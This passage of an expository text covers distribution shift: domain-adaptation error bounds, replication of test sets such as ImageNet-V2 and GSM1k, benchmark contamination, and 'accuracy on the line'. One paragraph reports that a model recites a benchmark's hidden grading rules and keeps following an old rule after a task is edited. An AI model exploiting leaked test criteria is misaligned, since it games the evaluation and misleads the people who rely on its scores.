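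Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which used 1,600 labelled Amazon reviews from each of five product categories, had far too little data to give meaningful numbers. They instead checked whether the terms of the bound were larger when target error was higher. When apparel reviews were the target, sources at a greater estimated distance also gave higher target error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was useless as a forecast of error. The ranking of sources was still informative and might help a developer choose between several sources of training data.

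### Why λ needs target labels

λ includes R_T(f*), the target error of the best joint model, so estimating it takes target labels. Anyone with enough of them to do this accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier in the first place, as Ben-David and colleagues remark. For the reviews they treated λ as negligible. This is plausible there, since a classifier that gives positive weight to words of praise and negative weight to words of complaint should work for any product.

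It isn't always plausible. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs swap labels, the divergence is zero and the source error is 5%. But any answer that was right in the source is wrong in the target, so the two errors of every model add up to 100%, and λ = 1. The bound is 5% + 0 + 100% = 105%, and the actual target error is 95%. The bound holds only because λ is so large, and λ can't be estimated from unlabelled pictures.

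When target labels are missing, the usual substitute is to assume covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no learning method without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of two further assumptions: that the source and target inputs are similar, or that some model in H has low error on both distributions.

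A learner can have high error on the new distribution even when a good joint model exists. In the earlier case of photographs and cartoons, covariate shift holds trivially, because no picture occurs in both distributions. Suppose H contains two models that are right about every photograph and give opposite answers for every cartoon. Either model could be right about all the cartoons, and λ = 0 in both cases. The learner sees the same data in both cases and has to give the same answers, so if it is wrong about 10% of the cartoons in one case, it is wrong about 90% in the other.

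Similar inputs don't guarantee a low target error either. Suppose the source hospital's device records only even numbers, the target hospital's records only odd numbers over the same wide range, and every model in H splits that range at a single threshold. These models can separate the two hospitals' readings barely better than chance, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift again holds trivially. But if even readings always have label 0 and odd readings label 1, a model with a perfect source score is wrong about every target patient.

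These examples are contrived, and typical shifts may not resemble them. An impossibility theorem shows only that a method that works without target labels must rely on some further property of the task, whether or not its users know which. Importance weighting, which gives source examples more weight if their inputs are more common in the target, must also rely on such a property. Ben-David and colleagues proved that two tasks can have indistinguishable training data even though reweighting greatly improves the result on one and makes it much worse on the other.

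Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually cheaper than labelled ones.

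### Discrepancy distance

The H-divergence deals with right and wrong answers. A hospital may also want to predict a number, such as the length of a patient's stay, where the size of the mistake matters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to such problems with the discrepancy distance:

disc(P_S, P_T) = max over h, h′ in H of |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|

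Here R_S(h, h′) is the average loss when one scores the answers of h against those of h′. For right-or-wrong answers, the discrepancy is half of d_HΔH. Mansour and colleagues also changed the rest of the bound. If f_S* is the best model in H for the source and f_T* the best for the target, then

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f_T*) + R_S(f, f_S*) + disc(P_S, P_T) + R_S(f_S*, f_T*)

for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The improvement is easiest to see when H contains a single model with 8% error on both distributions. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 8% plus a λ of 16% plus the discrepancy. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 8% plus the discrepancy. But finding f_T* and its error still takes target labels, so the new bound can be tighter without being easier to compute.

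### Making the distributions look alike

The divergence is the part of the bound that developers can reduce without target labels. Many have therefore trained neural networks to turn inputs into features that have the same distribution in source and target. In domain-adversarial training, for example, one network produces features and another is trained to predict from them which distribution an input came from. Training penalizes the first network when the second predicts correctly. Developers hope that low source error and low divergence together will lead to low target error.

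Zhao and colleagues give a small counterexample. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The model "label 1 between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes on either. Suppose the features are x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both distributions are then even between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the upper half has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. The source and target errors of any model that uses these features therefore add up to 100%, so a model with no source error gets every target input wrong. Aligning the inputs has raised λ from 0 to 1.

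In this example the labels are equally common in both distributions. If their frequencies differ, alignment always has a cost. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for any model f that works from features Z,

R_S(f) + R_T(f) ≥ ½ [d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))]²

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. The Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If pneumonia appears in 5% of summer X-rays and 30% of winter ones, the distance between the label distributions is about 0.29. With perfectly aligned features, the two errors must then add up to at least 4.3 percentage points.

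Simple counting gives a much stronger result here. If the features have the same distribution in both seasons, the model flags the same share of patients, q, in both. Its summer error is at least the difference between q and 5%, and its winter error is at least the difference between q and 30%, so the two add up to at least 25 points whatever q is. The pneumonia detector described earlier, which used no alignment, had errors of 2.4% in summer and 4.4% in winter, a total of less than 7 points that no detector with perfectly aligned features could achieve.

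Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between digit-image datasets with different digit frequencies. In four such transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, and they saw the same pattern with artificially unbalanced data. A team without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and wouldn't know when to stop training.

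### A bound for one model

The bounds on d_HΔH have to hold for every model in H, including many that nobody would deploy. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one particular model instead. For a model f and another classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(f, h′) = R_T(f, h′) − R_S(f, h′)

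If h′ were the true labelling rule, Δ would be exactly the error gap. The true rule is unknown, so they train a "critic", a simple linear classifier that agrees with f on source inputs as often as possible and disagrees with it on target inputs as often as possible. They then assume that the true gap is no larger than the critic's discrepancy. With n_S held-out source cases and n_T target inputs, the bound is

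R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where the hats mark estimates from the samples.

Suppose the hospital classifier has 8% source error, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patients and 20% of patients at the second hospital. The discrepancy is then 17 points. With 10,000 cases from each hospital and 99% confidence, sampling adds 3.4 points, so the bound is 28.4%. With 100,000 cases from each and 95% confidence, the sampling term would be 0.9 points, compared with 63 in the earlier calculation for the same sample size and confidence. It is much smaller here because the bound covers only one model and one critic, which the researchers fix before looking at the held-out cases.

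The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption, which Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The assumption seems reasonable because the critic is trained to make the model's error look large, while the true labels aren't chosen for that purpose. The proof therefore reduces the question of how large the gap is to whether the critic's estimate is pessimistic enough, which only experiments can answer.

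They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite and medical images, with several training methods. They set the confidence level at 99%. In the table, "average miss" is the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

| Critic uses | Bound held, ordinary training | Average miss | Bound held, domain-adversarial training | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
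| The model's internal features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| The model's output scores | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Output scores, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |

With ordinary training, four earlier methods that estimate accuracy without labels were closer on average, missing by 7 to 11 points. But their predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 10% to 29% of cases, so they were usually too optimistic. A team that would rather be too cautious therefore has good reason to prefer the critic. The critic is less useful for estimating the size of the gap, because its typical miss of 15 points is larger than the whole gap in the hospital example.

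The bound failed more often after domain-adversarial training, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. That training makes source and target harder to tell apart for any classifier that uses the features, which limits how far the critic can disagree with the model but doesn't limit the true error in the same way. When the bound failed in these cases, it overestimated accuracy by about 5 points on average.

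### Permission to refuse

A learning method could also decline to give a guarantee when the target data look unsuitable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) builds a theory on this idea. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a model or rejects the target data. Any model it returns must have target error at most ε, and it must return a model if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

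One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if the target moments up to some degree k differ noticeably from the source moments. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and uses the sign of the polynomial as its answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two low-degree polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. Moment matching plays a role similar to that of HΔH in the earlier proof, but testing it takes much less computation.

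Klivans and colleagues proved that such algorithms exist for flat boundaries, decision trees and several other simple classes when the source inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are uniformly random strings of +1 and −1. For some other classes, every such algorithm needs time exponential in the number of features, although ordinary learning is considerably faster. If no model in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus ε, and they proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

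The definition also has a practical weakness, because it requires acceptance only when the inputs haven't shifted at all. An algorithm that rejected every real hospital would still satisfy it. An algorithm's usefulness therefore depends on how much harmless shift it tolerates. The theorems also don't cover the large neural networks that hospitals and companies deploy.

### Concept shift with random labels

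Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound that replaces λ with the difference between the labelling rules, as in Theorem 1. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out a flaw in this term. If the source contains only photographs, the source distribution doesn't determine how g_S labels cartoons, so the difference between g_S and g_T on cartoons can take any value. Earlier bounds of this type also assume that each input has only one possible label, but two patients with identical X-rays may have different diagnoses.

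Chen and Xia's solution is to compare each source input with similar target inputs instead of identical ones. They use entropic optimal transport, which finds a cheap way to move the source inputs onto the target inputs, with a small penalty that spreads each input over several partners. The average cost of the move is their covariate shift, S_cov. The average difference between the label distributions of the partners is their concept shift, S_cpt. The bound is

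R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + L_f L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

L_f limits how fast the model's output can change with the input. L and L′ limit how fast the loss can change with the label and with the output. The bound covers regression and classification with many labels, as well as random labels.

The estimate of S_cpt uses target labels, though, and anyone who has those can measure the gap directly. This makes the method more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one. The estimate can also be positive when there is no concept shift. Suppose similar patients have a disease with probability 90% at both hospitals. Two partners drawn at random still have different diagnoses 18% of the time, so the estimate is 0.18 instead of 0. Chen and Xia prove a bound on this bias that depends on how unpredictable the labels are.

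Chen and Xia tried the method on data from a public contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and applied it to each of 120 others. Most of the estimated bounds were just above the actual errors, which is rare for a theoretical bound. Most of the shift was in how stability relates to the inputs, and Chen and Xia attribute the contestants' poor results on new families to this. On PACS, a set of photographs, drawings and other pictures, the bound was looser but still followed the trend of the test error. Both calculations used labels from the target.

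### What a hospital could report

Suppose the second hospital has to state in advance how often the classifier will be wrong. With only unlabelled patients, it can honestly report the critic's limit of 28.4% only if it also states the assumption that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic. The impossibility theorems apply to any vendor that promises a guaranteed error rate from unlabelled data, so a buyer should ask what the vendor is assuming about the labels.

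With the earlier random sample of 1,000 labelled patients and its 17.5% error, the hospital needs no such assumption. Hoeffding's inequality, which Rosenfeld and Garg use for their sampling term, adds

√[log(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)] ≈ 0.039

so the target error is at most 21.4% with 95% confidence. This holds for any kind of shift and any model, including one with billions of parameters, as long as later patients come from the same distribution as the sample. The 1,000 labels give a tighter and safer limit than 10,000 unlabelled patients and a critic. Unlabelled data can't replace them, for reasons that the tests of label-free methods make more concrete.

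Worst-case bounds also make distribution shift look less predictable than it often is. Across many models tested on the same pair of datasets, target accuracy often rises almost linearly with source accuracy, a pattern that none of these theorems predicts.

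## Experiments that rebuild or alter a test set

Researchers measure the gap by running the same models on a second labelled test set. They build this set either by collecting new examples with the original procedure or by altering the original examples in a controlled way.

### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification datasets on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has 1,000, such as goldfish and thrones.

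The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had also supplied the original CIFAR-10 pictures. Two of the researchers checked the labels, whereas paid students had done this for CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, the team went back to the photo site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked those showing a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old ImageNet pictures, so the team could choose ten new pictures per class with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. These 10,000 pictures make up ImageNet-V2.

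Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
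| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Even the smallest drop in the table is large in relative terms, since the best CIFAR-10 model's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

Let e_old and e_new be a model's share of mistakes on the two test sets, and let R_S and R_T be its true error on the distributions behind them. Then

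e_new − e_old = (R_S − e_old) + (R_T − R_S) + (e_new − R_T)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. It is positive if researchers have tuned their models to the specific images in the old test set, which makes the old score too good. The second is the distribution gap, which is the error gap as defined earlier. The third is the sampling gap, which comes from the random choice of images in the new test set.

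Luck can't explain the ImageNet result, because with 10,000 pictures the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. Most people expected tuning to explain the drop, but then the newest models should have lost the most, because they came out of the longest series of experiments on the same test pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet pictures, a straight-line relation that the next section takes up. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't exclude an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model.

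That left the distribution gap, and the team had more direct evidence for it. They built two further ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool, choosing pictures that more workers had recognised:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
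| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The pictures in all three sets have correct labels, but accuracy varies by 14 points across the sets, about as much as it does between the worst and best convolutional networks built after AlexNet. Models are evidently very sensitive to how easily people recognise a picture, so small differences in how the workers selected pictures could have caused the drop.

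### What noisy ratings did to the match

The old ImageNet pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment and the new ones had 0.73, so the new ones should have been slightly easier. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had made them harder than the old ones.

They explain the mechanism with coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

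Ten workers' opinions are also a small sample. The makers of ImageNet had already removed pictures that few people recognised, but the Flickr pool still contained many of them. A Flickr picture picked by eight of ten workers is therefore fairly likely to be a hard picture that a larger group would pick less often. An original ImageNet picture with the same eight votes is more likely to be one that about 80% of people would pick. Matching the two by their votes thus tends to pair ImageNet pictures with Flickr pictures that are harder to recognise, even though each rating is unbiased.

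In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that those in ImageNet follow a similar distribution shifted upwards. With n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the supposedly matched set has the same distribution of selection frequencies as ImageNet, and the rest has that of the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the share that resembles the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers per picture and still 9% with 40.

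The team then showed each old and new picture to 40 fresh workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Both were higher than in the first experiment, probably because the new team paid better and accepted only workers with good records. The better pay and screening are unlikely to explain the difference between the old and new pictures, because workers saw both kinds in the same grids and weren't told which was which. The original ratings showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five ratings per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

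To correct for the bias, they reweighted the ImageNet-V2 pictures so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old pictures. Using the 40 new ratings directly cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Since 40 ratings still give a noisy estimate, they tried two ways of removing the remaining bias. The jackknife, which estimates the bias by recomputing the result with one rating left out at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, about 30% of the original drop.

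Roughly eight of the 11.7 points that models lost on ImageNet-V2 arose because the new pictures were harder than their builders intended, so that part of the drop is little evidence of how models handle new pictures of the old kind. The correction also weakens the evidence that tuning to the old test set did not cause the drop. After the correction, each extra point on the old test set goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so newer models no longer clearly hold up better. The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real shift, from tuning that inflated all scores equally, or from bias that the correction missed. For example, the old pictures had passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

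The second hospital could make the same mistake by picking patients whose blood pressure, measured once, matches that of the developers' patients. If its patients are healthier overall, many of the matches will be people with normal blood pressure whose single reading happened to be high. A measured gap would then partly reflect how the hospital chose its sample. Taking several readings per patient would reduce the problem.

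### Damaging pictures in controlled steps

Altering the original pictures avoids the matching problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes camera noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression.

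This gives the experimenter a lot of control. The same goldfish appears with and without fog, under the same label, so a difference in accuracy can't come from a different choice of pictures or different labellers. One can also see how quickly a model gets worse as the fog thickens. (At the highest severities, some pictures may no longer show enough for anyone to recognise the object, so not every extra mistake is necessarily the model's fault.)

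Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average over all kinds of damage would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. If E_s,c(f) is the error of model f on damage of kind c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that its errors were, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it was wrong 76.7% of the time.

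A model can get a better mCE simply by being more accurate on clean pictures. To measure the loss itself, one first subtracts the clean error:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

Suppose a model errs on 24% of clean pictures and 60% of foggy ones, and AlexNet on 44% and 80%. The model's corruption error is 75, because its error on foggy pictures is 75% of AlexNet's. But its relative score is 100, which means no improvement on AlexNet, because fog added 36 points to both models' error. Real models showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50's clean error is 45% lower than AlexNet's, but its mCE is only 23% lower, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness between the two generations of networks.

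### Why artificial damage is a weak guide to natural change

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Their results bear on whether a model that scores well on the artificially damaged pictures in ImageNet-C will also cope with new photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2. They measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its score on ordinary pictures would predict. Among the models that weren't trained in the standard way, effective robustness to artificial damage correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation.

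ImageNet-V2 is an imperfect measure of distribution shift because much of the drop in accuracy on it comes from harder pictures. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other natural shifts, including photographs of household objects in unusual settings and frames from videos.

Synthetic fog and noise alter a picture's pixels but not its content, whereas a new set of photographs may show objects from other angles, against other backgrounds or in other varieties. Learning to ignore noise therefore doesn't teach a network to recognise a chair lying on its side. Taori and colleagues found that brightness changes and blur predicted natural robustness better than most other corruptions, although training on them didn't produce natural robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise reports that carefully selected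 corruptions predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do.

Artificial damage is still the right test when the deployed system's inputs will have the same damage. If the second hospital's X-ray machine takes blurry pictures, blurring the developers' pictures is a sensible and easy experiment, though it doesn't cover other differences between the hospitals.

### GSM1k and leaked questions

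Developers train language models on web text that may include the questions and answers of public tests. When it does, the result is an extreme case of the adaptivity gap in the three-part split above, because the old test score makes R_S look lower than it is.

Memorised answers can make a model's accuracy drop on a rebuilt test even when the distribution hasn't changed. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new questions of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to 30% of the original test. It scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% on the original test and 70% on the rebuilt one, a drop of 9 points. With the same leak, a model that can solve 95% of new questions would score 96.5% on the original test and drop by only 1.5 points, so a small drop doesn't show that nothing leaked.

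In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to resemble GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and checked difficulty in several ways. People trying to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

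Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores dropped for almost every size of Phi and Mistral model, but hardly at all for the strongest models of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strong models had learned to solve such problems, even where some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have kept only that model's training data clean.

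Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests memorisation, but one of the models with the largest drops didn't assign the text especially high probability, and the Llemma models barely dropped even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score without any test problems leaking into the training data, by training on very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on the test.

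Later experiments deliberately put test questions in the training data to measure how this affects results. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the tests. Its score on one mathematics contest rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while its score on another stayed at 77.5%. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), even one copy of a mathematics test in the training text gave small models a lower loss than the usual trend predicts for clean data with unlimited computing power. More training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

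### Models that recite the test

A drop in accuracy on new questions is indirect evidence that the test questions leaked into a model's training data. The model's ability to complete a test question from only its opening is stronger evidence. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question in the MATH-500 test set, could complete more than half of them.

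Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, applied a stricter check to four base models, which have not yet had their final training as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the right answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the programming test HumanEval, where it also reproduced the official solutions and copied a spelling mistake.

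Qin and colleagues then recomputed the scores on 20 tests, counting every recited question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but its corrected score isn't an estimate of how it would do on new questions. The correction is too harsh on the recited questions, some of which the model could surely solve without having seen them, and too lenient on any questions it may have memorised but didn't recite. Measuring how well the model does without the leak requires a rebuilt test.

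### Leaks, harder questions and faulty tests

For most recent tests, it is difficult to tell whether a model scores lower because the older problems leaked into its training data or because the new ones are harder. Contests such as the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, supply new problems every year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem on which it finished. The paper's explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since having seen a problem before could also help a model finish.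 With only 30 new problems, the 95% interval around 36.7% also extends about 17 points on each side.

Changing the numbers in an old problem keeps the difficulty closer to the original. *VAR-MATH* (2025) did this with AIME problems, and the result depends heavily on the scoring. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 10.8% to 3.2% when it had to solve every version of a problem to get credit, but only to 7.9% with partial credit. Strict scoring lowers the score even without a leak, because a model that solves each version independently with probability 0.8 solves five out of five versions only 33% of the time. With partial credit, the drop was 2.9 points, which is less than one problem in a 30-problem contest.

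The most recent experiments alter programming tasks. DeepSWE, as Epoch AI describes it, consists of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit leakage. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks. Qin and colleagues ran two current Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpret the drops as a sign that developers had optimised for tasks of this kind, not as proof of a leak. The altered tasks may also be harder, and ruling this out would require comparing human solving times, as was done for GSM1k.

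Terminal-Bench, which gives models command-line tasks and grades them with hidden tests, provides more specific evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task mentions none. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported this behaviour, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which greater difficulty wouldn't explain.

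Scores also change when the makers of a test repair it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two versions of Terminal-Bench. After repairs, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 69% on one task and from 5% to 80% on another. It fell from 53% to 37% on a third, because the old grading program lacked the right answer and accepted wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and leaked training data as reasons for abandoning a programming benchmark that the company published in 2024. Anyone who compares scores on an old and a new test therefore has to check the grading as well as the questions.

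## Comparing many models on the same pair of datasets

Recht and colleagues found that models' scores on the rebuilt test sets rose almost in a straight line with their scores on the original ones. To look for this pattern elsewhere, researchers train many models on one source, measure each model's accuracy on held-out source data and labelled target data, and plot one point per model. If the points lie near a line, a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy, even when the gap between them is large. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

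### The probit transform

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line can't describe it over the whole range. Researchers therefore stretch both axes, usually with the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. A table of the normal distribution gives 0.782 for the first and 0.440 for the second. AlexNet's 56.5% and 44.0% become 0.164 and −0.151. The line through these two models is

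Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = 0.955 × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − 0.307

PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original test set, which is 0.950 on the probit scale. The fitted line gives 0.955 × 0.950 − 0.307 = 0.600, or 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Its actual score there was 72.2%.

### Where the line fits

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* to see how far the pattern extends. Some of their data came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. Its FMoW dataset contains satellite images, with source images from 2002 to 2013 and target images from 2016 to 2018. Its iWildCam dataset contains animal photos, and the target photos come from cameras that supplied no training data.

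R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
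| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Training a model for longer, or on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training images, only moved it along this line.

A line with a high R² can still make prediction errors large enough to matter to a user. A high R² is easier to reach when the models range from very bad to very good, because the line has more variation to explain. In a later comparison of 148 models on CIFAR-10.2, a line with an R² of 0.981 missed the target accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average.

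WILDS also shows why it is necessary to check which scores a gap compares. On FMoW, the score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. In the hospital example, the gap is 9.5 points on average and 10 points in the worse group. Comparing the first hospital's average error (8%) with the second hospital's worse-group error (30%) gives 22 points, but this includes the difference between the average and the worse group that already existed at the first hospital.

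### A simple case that produces a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theoretical model in which the line follows from a short calculation. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Source inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy satisfies

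Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

In the target, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The last term differs between classifiers, but it is tiny when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand. With 100,000 features and β/(γσ) = 0.5, it stays below 0.005 with 95% probability. All classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

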